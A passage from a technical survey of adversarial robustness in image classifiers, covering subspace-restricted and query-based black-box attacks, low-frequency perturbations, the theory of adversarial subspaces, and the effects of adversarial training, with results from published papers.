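With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 50, the weight along the signal is 0.1 and the noise remainder has length 0.32. The model is therefore about three times as sensitive to the remainder's direction, which has no effect on the correct output, as it is to the signal. It still predicts well because the noise in new inputs is random and rarely lines up with the remainder. Its mean squared error on new inputs is 0.1, compared with a variance of 1 in their correct outputs. But a perturbation along the remainder that is a tenth as long as an input's noise changes the output by about 7, while a random noise perturbation of the same length typically changes it by only 0.03.

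The title refers to the odd fact that such models can predict new inputs well while fitting their own training data badly. Each training input contains one of the noise vectors in the remainder, so the model's output for it is too high (11 instead of 1 in this example). Ranade and Sahai describe the training inputs as the model's own adversarial examples.

The ratio √(γn/d) is the earlier (ε/σ)√(N/k) with signal size ε = √γ and noise standard deviation σ = 1. It was 25 for the artificial data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, so the informative direction dominated, as Jetley and colleagues would expect. In the regression example, there are 1,000 noise dimensions for every training input, so the ratio is only 0.32 and the noise dominates. Researchers cannot calculate this ratio for a real image classifier without knowing its informative directions, and a nonlinear network may not follow this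 formula.

The choice of remedy depends on the source of the sensitivity. In the regression model, the noise remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many examples would make it a tenth as long. More data would not reduce the weight along the signal, which the model needs for its predictions. It also would not remove a planted weakness of the kind Tanay and colleagues describe if the new images, like the old ones, did not vary along the planted direction. A defender who found that direction could remove the weakness without losing any accuracy.

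## Attacks restricted to a chosen subspace

Some attacks change an image only along combinations of a few chosen directions, such as low-frequency waves. The subspace margin, which is the length of the shortest successful perturbation within those directions, is never smaller than the full margin. Restricting the search can still make a good perturbation much easier to find, especially for an attacker who cannot compute gradients.

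### The restricted gradient step

Write the perturbation as δ = Bz, where the k columns of the matrix B are the chosen directions and z holds one number for each. A gradient attack then works as follows:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. Compute the pixel gradient of the loss at x + Bz.
3. Multiply it by Bᵀ. By the chain rule, this gives the gradient with respect to z.
4. Take a step in z.
5. Compare the size of Bz, not of z, with the budget, and shrink z if Bz is too large.
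6. Repeat from step 2.

If the columns of B are orthonormal, Bz and z have the same ℓ2 length, so an ℓ2 budget can apply to either. An ℓ∞ budget has to apply to the pixel perturbation Bz, and clipping each entry of Bz to fit the budget can push it out of the subspace. For example, suppose the only allowed direction is (2, 1, 0, 0), the perturbation is (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) and the budget is 0.1. Clipping gives (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), which is outside the subspace. Halving z instead gives (0.1, 0.05, 0, 0), which meets the budget and stays in the subspace.

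If the attacker on the toy classifier can use only the directions (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, the restricted gradient Bᵀw is (√2, 0). The attack therefore moves along the first direction alone and reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tried this on ImageNet with low-frequency DCT waves. Step 3 then means transforming the pixel gradient and dropping its high-frequency coefficients. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with a loss that reaches zero once the class changes. The lengths in the table are calculated from the mean squared errors the paper reports, and the last column applies the √(d/m) rule for random subspaces.

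| Dimensions searched | Success rate | Typical ℓ2 length | Expected length in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 | 16 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 | 33 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 | 65 |

The attack still fooled the network on every image when restricted to low-frequency waves spanning one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. In a random subspace of that size, the perturbations would have to be eight times as long, so the low-frequency waves must contain far more of the gradient than the same number of random directions.

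### Estimating a gradient from queries

Many attackers can send images to a classifier and see its output but cannot inspect the network. Their attacks are called black-box attacks, while attacks made with full access to the network are called white-box attacks.

If the classifier returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the slope of f along a unit direction u as (f(x + hu) − f(x))/h for a small step h. This takes one query per direction and one for the original image. Five queries are enough to recover the toy classifier's weights, but estimating the full gradient for one ImageNet image would take 150,529. Restricting the search to k directions reduces the number of queries to k + 1.

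Natural evolution strategies (NES) need fewer queries but give a rougher estimate. The attacker adds N random noise vectors vᵢ to the image, each with variance σ² per coordinate, and computes

∇L(x) ≈ (1/(Nσ²)) Σ L(x + vᵢ)vᵢ.

The attacker averages random noise vectors and gives more weight to those that raise the loss, which shifts the average toward the gradient. To restrict the search to the chosen subspace, the attacker draws the noise vectors from it.

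Some classifiers return only a label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, estimate the gradient from labels by working at the boundary, where even a tiny step can change the label:

1. Take another image that already has the wrong label the attacker wants. On the straight line from it to the image under attack, use binary search to find where the label changes.
2. From that boundary point, take a tiny step along each of N random unit directions in the subspace. Record +1 if the wrong label remains and −1 if it does not.
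3. Multiply each direction by its +1 or −1, and average the results. This is the gradient estimate.
4. Move along the estimate, then use binary search to return to the boundary in the direction of the original image.
5. Repeat until the perturbation is small enough or the queries run out.

Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the gradient's full length. If the steps are tiny and the N directions are orthogonal, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

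cρ√(N/k),

where c is between 2/π and 1, and about 0.8 for large k. The formula follows from a short calculation:

1. Within the subspace, the cosine between a random direction and the projected gradient has an average absolute value of c/√k.
2. The label reveals the sign of this cosine, so after step 3 of the attack every direction leans toward the gradient.
3. The N directions together have a component of Nc/√k along the projected gradient, on average. Their sum has length √N, which makes its cosine with the projected gradient c√(N/k).
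4. The projected gradient itself has a cosine of ρ with the full gradient, which supplies the remaining factor.

With 100 queries and all 150,528 dimensions, the expected cosine is only about 0.02. A random subspace does not improve it, because ρ is then about √(k/d) and the k cancels. Fewer dimensions therefore save queries only if the subspace contains more than its share of the gradient. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached ρ = 0.5. By the formula, this doubles the cosine to about 0.04, which would otherwise take four times as many queries. (They give a value of about 0.06, which is more than their formula allows.)

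### Low-frequency attacks from 2018 to 2020

Guo and colleagues added the low-frequency restriction to two existing black-box attacks on ResNet-50. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, starts from a misclassified noise image and takes random steps toward the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified. They used the other attack, NES, to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the median number of queries over successful runs.

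| Attack | All directions | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The subspace probably accounts for only part of the boundary attack's improvement. The original version makes two queries per step, while the low-frequency version uses a fixed noise size and needs only one. This alone would halve the query count, leaving an improvement by a factor of about 1.8, the same as for NES. The boundary attack also counted as successful at a perturbation ℓ2 length of 12.27, six times the typical length that the white-box attack needed.

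The restriction made a bigger difference against JPEG compression and a reduction to 3 bits of colour depth, two defences that process the image before classification. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version brought the average perturbation down to about the success threshold without needing information about which defence was in use.

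Li and colleagues test the subspace more cleanly, because they compare QEBA with HopSkipJump, the label-only attack it builds on. They tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. One contained small images enlarged to full size, another low-frequency DCT waves, and the third the principal components of gradients from five other networks. The table gives the percentage of attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 that produced a chosen wrong label within the same ℓ2 threshold of 12.27.

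| Queries | All directions | Enlarged images | Low frequencies | Gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 20,000 | 84 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

With only 50 pairs of images, each pair counts for two percentage points, so the test is too small to rank the three subspaces. Their advantage over searching all directions is much larger. The gradient components required 280,000 images to compute and did no better than ordinary smooth patterns.

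### Fewer dimensions or lower frequencies

Restricting an attack to low frequencies changes both the number and the kind of directions it can use. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated these two changes by restricting attacks to the same number of DCT frequencies each time, chosen from the low, middle or high range or at random. Their attack was PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They tested it on an undefended ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained one combined with each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition. These defences process the image before it reaches the network, for instance by removing noise or resizing it at random.

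Low frequencies worked better than the other three choices in every setting, so the benefit does not come from having fewer dimensions. This agrees with the query formula, in which restricting the attack to a random subspace gives no benefit.

Low-frequency perturbations computed on other networks transferred to the defended models much better than unrestricted ones did, except when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, which rarely worked with either method. The restriction did not improve transfer between undefended networks, and it made white-box attacks on the undefended network less effective. The defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended network, and the competition's winning defence, a trained denoiser, added no protection against them.

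Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences worked mainly against perturbations outside the low frequencies. At the competition's ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the low-frequency perturbations were visible but did not change what a person would recognise in the picture.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, a white-box attack using all 32 by 32 frequencies caused errors on 54.6 percent of images. This fell to 37.0 percent with the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies and 26.5 percent with the lowest 4 by 4. The network misclassified 12.9 percent of images without any attack, so attacking only the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies, which make up 48 of the 3,072 input directions, still raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points.

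### When a subspace contains adversarial perturbations

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give conditions under which a subspace V must contain short adversarial perturbations for many inputs. They consider a classifier with two classes and inputs with a positive score. For their main bound, the conditions are:

- **Alignment.** For all but a share γ₁ of inputs, the projection of the gradient onto V has at least α times the gradient's length.
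- **Strong gradients.** For all but a share γ₂ of inputs, the gradient has length at least β.
- **Near-linearity.** Moving an input by up to R changes its gradient by at most θ, where θ is less than αβ.

Then for any ℓ2 budget ε up to R, the fool ratio within V is at least

P(f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − γ₁ − γ₂.

The probability is the share of inputs whose estimated margin is small enough. For a random subspace, the bound applies to the average fool ratio. The proof follows one step of the restricted attack:

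1. Move the input a distance ε against the projected gradient. If the gradient stayed constant, the score would fall by at least εα‖∇f(x)‖₂.
2. Changes in the gradient along the way can reduce this fall by at most θε.
3. The score therefore reaches zero if f(x) ≤ ε(α‖∇f(x)‖₂ − θ).
4. Dividing by ‖∇f(x)‖₂, which is at least β, gives the condition inside the probability. The bound then subtracts the shares of inputs that may lack alignment or a strong gradient.

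For a linear classifier, θ is zero and the bound is exact. When an attack can change only the first two pixels of the toy classifier's input, α is 1/√2, which gives the subspace margin of 0.28.

A separate theorem assumes that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, instead of assuming near-linearity. For budgets up to αβ/L, the fool ratio is at least P(f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ αε/2) − γ₁ − γ₂. The factor of 2 allows for the curvature of the score.

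The best subspace is one that contains most of the gradients. One such subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix, computed after scaling each gradient to length 1. If s is the sum of those eigenvalues, the share γ₁ of poorly aligned inputs is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) for any α below √s. For example, if s is 0.9 and α is 0.5, at least 87 percent of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. This helps explain why singular vectors of gradients or Jacobians make good universal perturbations.

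These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the extra term −(x₁ − x₂)², the toy classifier's gradient has no component along "first pixel up, second down", so α is zero for that direction. Yet the boundary is only 0.45 away along it. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the fool ratio, but it doesn't apply here because it requires a convex score and the extra term makes the score concave.

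They prove that the conditions hold for some wide networks with random hidden weights, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They could not extend the theory to fully trained networks. Their bounds stayed below the measured fool ratios for a trained LeNet that separated the digits 0 and 8. But they calculated those bounds with θ = 0 and no limit on R, as if the network were exactly linear, so the test supports the linear approximation but does not check the near-linearity condition.

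In a preprint of the same paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) also consider a class whose inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Moving every input by ε in any one direction then pushes at least a fraction 1 − e^(−dε²/8) of them out of the ball, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is about 98 percent. Real images do not fill a region evenly, so the result shows the effect of dimension alone and does not predict how a real classifier behaves.

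### Recent query attacks

Newer attacks still use low-frequency subspaces. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws its noise from a sixteenth of the DCT dimensions and assumes that the classifier returns its scores. It estimates gradients to find a good first boundary point. It then estimates the gradient there, weighting each noise vector by the gap between the wrong and correct classes' scores, and searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original image. It can also remove the correct class from the classifier's top K answers, not just from first place.

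The table gives the success rates, in percent, of attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 that only have to change the top prediction. The baseline is Square Attack, which randomly alters small blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that help.

| Queries | Square Attack, ℓ2 up to 1 | GSBA^K, ℓ2 up to 1 | Square Attack, ℓ2 up to 2 | GSBA^K, ℓ2 up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
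| 5,000 | 50.2 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 85.3 |
| 10,000 | 58.1 | 76.8 | 85.6 | 94.6 |
| 30,000 | 76.1 | 87.9 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

A length of 2 is about what the white-box attack needed in Guo and colleagues' test, and a sixth of the threshold they set for their label-only attack. An attack that uses scores has more information than one that uses only labels, so the two black-box results are not directly comparable. The two methods in the table also differ in many ways besides their search directions, so the gap between their results does not measure the benefit of low frequencies.

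### Searching a generative model's latent space

The allowed directions can differ from image to image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator's encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack changes the code so that the decoded image fools one network, then tests that image on others. For a small change in the code, the decoder's Jacobian serves as B, but it varies between images and as the code changes.

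At each of 150 steps, the attack decodes the image, averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, and updates the code. Every ten steps it also smooths the change to the code. The resulting perturbations are mostly low-frequency.

Shaar and colleagues' latent attack, computed on a ResNet-50, fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 71.3 percent of images, compared with 49.5 percent for the best rival attack. Its success rate averaged 70.8 percent over five defences, compared with 47.9 percent for the best rival. Pixel attacks transferred better to some convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, where the best one reached 98.2 percent and the latent attack 92.8 percent.

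The latent attack also made larger changes than its stated ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 suggests, because it penalises changes beyond that limit but does not prevent them. Its reported image quality corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255 per pixel value, which no perturbation within the limit could produce. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack already causes a change of about 13/255. In a small test, eight people judged 19.0 percent of the attacked images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5 percent of the originals. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes rather than from finding better directions.

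### What a failed search rules out

Shaar and colleagues point out that their decoder may be unable to produce some effective perturbations, especially ones with fine detail. Every restricted attack has this limitation. On the toy classifier, for example, an attack that can only raise one pixel and lower another by the same amount fails at any budget.

Vision-language models are vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on low frequencies alone, on high frequencies alone and on unrestricted pixels. Each version succeeded more than 79 percent of the time. The models may still be more sensitive to one band than the other, because a budget large enough for most attacks to succeed can hide a difference in margins.

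A successful restricted attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that perturbation budget, since an unrestricted attack with the same budget could use the same perturbation. A failed one gives no information about directions outside its subspace, and may have missed adversarial perturbations within it. Unrestricted attacks can miss these perturbations too. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, low-frequency perturbations broke the defended models, but the unrestricted attack often did not find them, even though its search space included them.

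Testing a subspace and then everything orthogonal to it still leaves out the combinations. Suppose an attacker of the toy classifier has an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Changing only the first two pixels fails, because the boundary is 0.28 away, and changing only the last two fails for the same reason. Changing all four together succeeds at 0.2. For any linear classifier, the full margin r and the margins r₁ and r₂ in two orthogonal subspaces that together span the input space satisfy

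1/r² = 1/r₁² + 1/r₂².

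## Which directions adversarial training protects

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations chosen to raise its loss, uses attacks to build a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights and y for the correct class, it is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The inner maximum has no closed-form solution for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. Each PGD step needs another gradient computation, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as long as ordinary training. The objective sets the same perturbation budget for every direction, but training increases the margin much more in some directions than in others.

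### The objective for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximization has an exact solution. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. On the toy classifier, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2, so adversarial training computes the loss at 0.2.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a pixel is worth using only if the classes differ enough there. Suppose one class lies at (0.3, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and the other at the negative of that point, and the budget is 0.1. Each unit of weight on the first pixel adds 0.3 to the score, of which the attacker can take back 0.1. Each unit on any other pixel adds 0.05, and the attacker can take away twice that. Adversarial training therefore sets the last three weights to zero:

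| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, up to scale | (0.3, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ∞ margin | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ℓ2 margin | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Distance along the first pixel | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Distance along the second pixel | 1.95 | none |

The biggest change is along the last three pixels, where the distance to the boundary was already almost 20 times the budget. Once the weights on these pixels are zero, the gradient along them is also zero, so the attack no longer changes them.

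With an ℓ2 budget instead, the penalty ε‖w‖₂ depends only on the length of the weight vector, so the best direction for the weights in this example would stay the same.

### Margins before and after adversarial training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, although the linear example does not predict it for these attacks. They adversarially trained a LeNet on MNIST, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then measured margins in blocks of neighbouring DCT frequencies. Margins were much larger than after standard training, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies. The ImageNet result is surprising because the standard network's high-frequency margins were already far larger than the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the standard network relied partly on high frequencies, but the adversarially trained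 one did not use them.

They also measured the frequencies of the perturbations during training on CIFAR-10 and found nearly all the energy at low frequencies throughout. Training had moved the images in low-frequency directions, yet the boundary had receded most in the orthogonal, high-frequency directions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare adversarial training to their experiment on artificial data, where a small shift along one direction made the network stop using an alternating pattern along another. They argue that the small shifts in adversarial training likewise keep the network from using some features, so it becomes invariant along them.

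In a further test, they replaced 100 random CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions from DeepFool and trained an existing ResNet-18 a little longer. Its test accuracy stayed at 90 percent, but the boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of the original perturbations. The boundary changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images. This supports the claim that small shifts can have large effects, but the increase in distance they report is along the attacked directions, not orthogonal ones.

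A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbations contain little high-frequency energy because the defence is working, as with the last three pixels in the linear example. PGD attacks whatever the network currently responds to. If the network began to rely on fragile high-frequency features, the attack would exploit them and the rising loss would push the network away from them again. Measuring the perturbations does not distinguish this explanation from the one that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose.

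Paiton and colleagues found flatter, more distant boundaries, which also suggest that protection extends well beyond a single direction. However, the Fourier heat maps show a weakness at the lowest frequencies.

### Whether sensitivity moves elsewhere

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that PGD training suppresses sensitivity in the attacked direction and can leave the remaining sensitivity concentrated in other directions. The argument is about the encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into an internal representation, from which a decoder makes a prediction.

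The theory starts with ordinary training in a linear model. The label depends on a signal s and a nuisance n, such as scanner artefacts that happen to predict a diagnosis:

y = w_s·s + ρ w_n·n + noise.

All the variables are Gaussian, w_n has length 1, and training minimises the mean squared error. The proof has three main steps:

1. The best prediction uses the nuisance, so it changes at rate ρ along w_n.
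2. The decoder can magnify a change in the representation by at most a factor L.
3. The encoder must therefore change at a rate of at least ρ/L along w_n.

Ordinary training cannot remove this sensitivity without increasing its error. However, the limit applies only to the encoder. Making the representation ten times smaller and the decoder ten times steeper would lower the limit tenfold without changing any predictions.

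The argument is weaker when extended to adversarial training. Rajput shows that PGD training need not remove sensitivity orthogonal to the attack, but this does not imply that the sensitivity grows. PGD also searches for a new attack at every update, so it can attack a direction that has become vulnerable. Part of the argument uses the ratio of the encoder's total squared sensitivity to its squared sensitivity along the attacked direction. Rajput expects PGD training to lower this ratio to its minimum of 1, but at that value all the sensitivity lies along the attacked direction, which is the opposite of sensitivity moving to other directions.

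Rajput tested the prediction on a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The main measure, a class-layout score, is the average distance between representations of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres. Lower scores mean tighter classes. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the summed squared sensitivities over all orthogonal input directions. The last column gives the share of its accuracy that a simple classifier applied to the encoder's sixth layer kept under Gaussian noise of strength 0.2.

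| Training | Class-layout score | Jacobian norm | Accuracy kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.093 | 34.58 | 52% |
| Gaussian matching | 0.904 | 8.08 | 83% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 1.353 | 2.99 | 86% |

Rajput's alternative, Gaussian matching, penalises changes in the representation caused by adding random noise to the image. It treats all directions equally, so the single worst direction makes up only a small part of the penalty.

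PGD training gave the worst class layout, as Rajput predicted, but the layout score is computed on unperturbed images. It doesn't measure how the network responds to perturbations, so it isn't evidence that sensitivity moved from some directions to others. The other two measures, the squared Jacobian norm and accuracy under noise, do involve perturbations, and both improved. The squared Jacobian norm fell by a factor of about 130, so any increase in sensitivity in some directions was much smaller than the decrease in others. Representation scale could explain part of that fall, but not the higher accuracy under noise.

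The findings about class layout and margins can both be right, because a network's representations of cats can spread out while the boundary between cats and dogs moves farther from most of the images. Showing that PGD training moves vulnerability to other directions would require finding directions in which the boundary came closer. The margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured suggest that the boundary moved farther away instead, although they cover only a sample of directions.

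### Finding sensitive directions without input gradients

If a network is sensitive mainly in a few directions, a defender could train against those and skip the search. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, calculate such directions from the ReLU layers, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

1. Run the image through the network and record a layer's values z just before the ReLU.
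2. Subtract z from the ReLU's output. For z = (3, −4, −3), the output is (3, 0, 0) and the difference is (0, 4, 3).
3. Multiply the difference by the transposed weights of that layer and all earlier ones, ignoring the ReLUs in between. This gives one direction in pixel space.
4. Repeat for each ReLU layer.

Each layer contributes one direction because, for a given input, a ReLU has the same effect as removing a single component of z. In the example, that component lies along (0, 4, 3)/5. Equivalently, the output is the average of z and its mirror image |z|. The method is named after this mirror operation, a Householder reflection.

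For training, Johnson and Rim pass the differences forward instead of back. They multiply each one by the weights of the later layers, again ignoring the ReLUs, to get a change in the class scores. They multiply this change by a random factor between −1 and 1, add it to the actual scores, and penalise the network if its predicted class becomes less probable. Training needs no attack and no gradient with respect to the image.

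They tested the directions on a convolutional network for MNIST. After rewriting its pooling layers as ReLU layers, they had seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. AutoAttack, with perturbations up to a tenth of the image's ℓ2 length, lowered the network's accuracy by 28.01 percentage points. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the subspace spanned by the seven directions reduced this loss to 9.20 points. Removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42 points.

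The subspace contains an important part of the perturbations, but random directions are a weak baseline. In a linear two-class classifier, removing the component along the weight vector w would undo every attack. Removing the input gradients of the class scores would be a stronger baseline. The seven directions are also weak attacks by themselves. Moving along them one at a time, up to three times the AutoAttack budget, fooled the network on 7.79 percent of images, compared with 1.88 percent for random directions.

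The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack. The budget is the perturbation's ℓ2 length as a share of the image's.

| Budget | Standard | Householder | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| 0.02 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.05 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.10 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.15 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

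Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at budgets up to about 0.02. Even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy at those budgets, so the methods differ little there. The result at 0.10 is more informative, with the method providing about three quarters of the improvement that 40-step PGD training does. It does worse against ℓ∞ attacks, with an accuracy of 70.05 percent at a budget of 0.1, compared with 88.67 percent for 40-step PGD training and 25.00 percent for the standard network.

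Larger perturbations switch more ReLUs on or off, so directions calculated at the original image become less accurate. The method also doesn't use the correct label. It finds directions in which the network amplifies changes, which are not always the directions in which the decision boundary is closest.

A network can seem robust merely because its gradients are useless to an attacker. To check for this, Johnson and Rim attacked their network with perturbations computed on other networks, which might work better than direct attacks if the network's own gradients were misleading. The direct attack was the strongest. At a budget of 0.075, it reduced accuracy to 94.94 percent, compared with 97.28 percent for perturbations from a second network trained the same way and 98.47 percent for perturbations from the standard network. AutoAttack also includes the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.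 These checks give no sign that misleading gradients explain the robustness, though they cover only one small network.

Each pass through the training data took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD training and about 13.4 seconds for three-step PGD training. Three-step training takes about as long and protects better at larger budgets. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, so it is unknown whether a few directions would be enough for photographs.

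### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Making a classifier invariant in some directions can reduce its margin in others. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, prove this for small pixel perturbations and colour changes. They assume that the gradient g must have a component of a certain size along a useful direction u, so that g·u ≥ C. For ℓ2 perturbations, the shortest such gradient has length

C/‖u‖₂.

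If g must also be orthogonal to a set V of colour directions, the shortest gradient has length

C/dist(u, V),

where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to V. This gradient is longer whenever u lies partly in V, and a longer gradient means a smaller margin for the same score.

For the toy classifier, let u = (1, 1, 1, 1) and C = 4. The shortest gradient is w itself, with length 2. For the classifier to ignore a brightening of the first two pixels, its weights must become (0, 0, 2, 2), with length 2.83. If the input's score is still 0.4, its ℓ2 margin falls from 0.2 to 0.14.

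There is no such drawback if V is orthogonal to u. This may be why adversarial training can widen high-frequency margins so much on ImageNet, where networks make little use of high frequencies. But the theorem compares the shortest possible gradients, and trained networks may have much longer ones.

Xie and colleagues trained networks on seven attacks together, two with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets and five that change colours. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The ℓ∞ attack is a version of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and ACE is a colour filter.

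| Training method | No attack | ℓ∞ | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all losses | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

RAMP, an earlier method for combining norms, matched a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks but had almost no protection against the colour filter, ACE. On CIFAR-10, however, the same method and architecture gave the reverse result, with 3.3 percent accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 38.4 percent under ACE. This suggests that much of the imbalance comes from details of training, not only from an unavoidable conflict between directions.

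TaFD uses different parts of the network for different attacks. It groups attacks by the frequencies and colours they change, and a small classifier predicts which of six groups an input belongs to. Some layers then split their features by frequency and send them to filters trained for that group. Most of the benefit comes from having separate filters for each group. Removing the grouping lowered average robust accuracy from 31.9 to 26.0 percent, while removing only the frequency split lowered it to 29.4 percent.

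An attacker might try to send an image to the wrong filters. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attack that rewards errors by the group classifier. The attack often caused these errors, but never lowered the network's accuracy below its level under the ordinary attack. This is only moderate evidence of security, because the added term can make the attack less effective at causing misclassification. Attacking each of the six routes directly would be a harder test. The networks also trained on the same kinds of attack used in the test, so the scores do not show protection against new ones.

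### Diffusion models and current robust accuracy

The most accurate robust classifiers still use ordinary min-max training, but with much more data. Much of it now comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also uses diffusion models while the classifier trains on perturbed images, adding a loss that moves the classifier's internal representation closer to the diffusion model's.

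On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the extra loss raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a vision transformer trained on 50 million synthetic images from 71.31 to 72.03 percent. The synthetic images made a larger difference. A WideResNet trained with the extra loss but no synthetic images reached 57.71 percent, while a slightly smaller one trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 67.86 percent.

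The extra loss helped more against attacks in a norm that the networks had not trained on. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with synthetic data and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy by 0.65 percentage points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 5.06 points under ℓ2 attacks of length 2. A perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can reach an ℓ2 length of about 6, but only by changing nearly all the pixels. An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its change on fewer pixels.

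The highest confirmed score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the RobustBench ranking is 73.71 percent. The network that achieved it, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, classifies 93.68 percent of unperturbed images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists this network first. A modified version that suppresses small variations in the hidden features scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the modified version highest because it uses only AutoAttack scores.

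*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's comparison scored 62.12 percent.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Across the RobustBench models, Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than standard networks of the same or a similar architecture on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets, and 8.52 points less on ImageNet. Some of this loss is to be expected if adversarial training makes networks ignore fragile but useful features, such as the high frequencies in CIFAR-10.

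Larger models and datasets also seem to extend protection to perturbations outside the training budget. Wang reports that large-scale ℓ∞ training beat the previous best results for ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 percentage points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1.

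## Certificates for a standard norm ball

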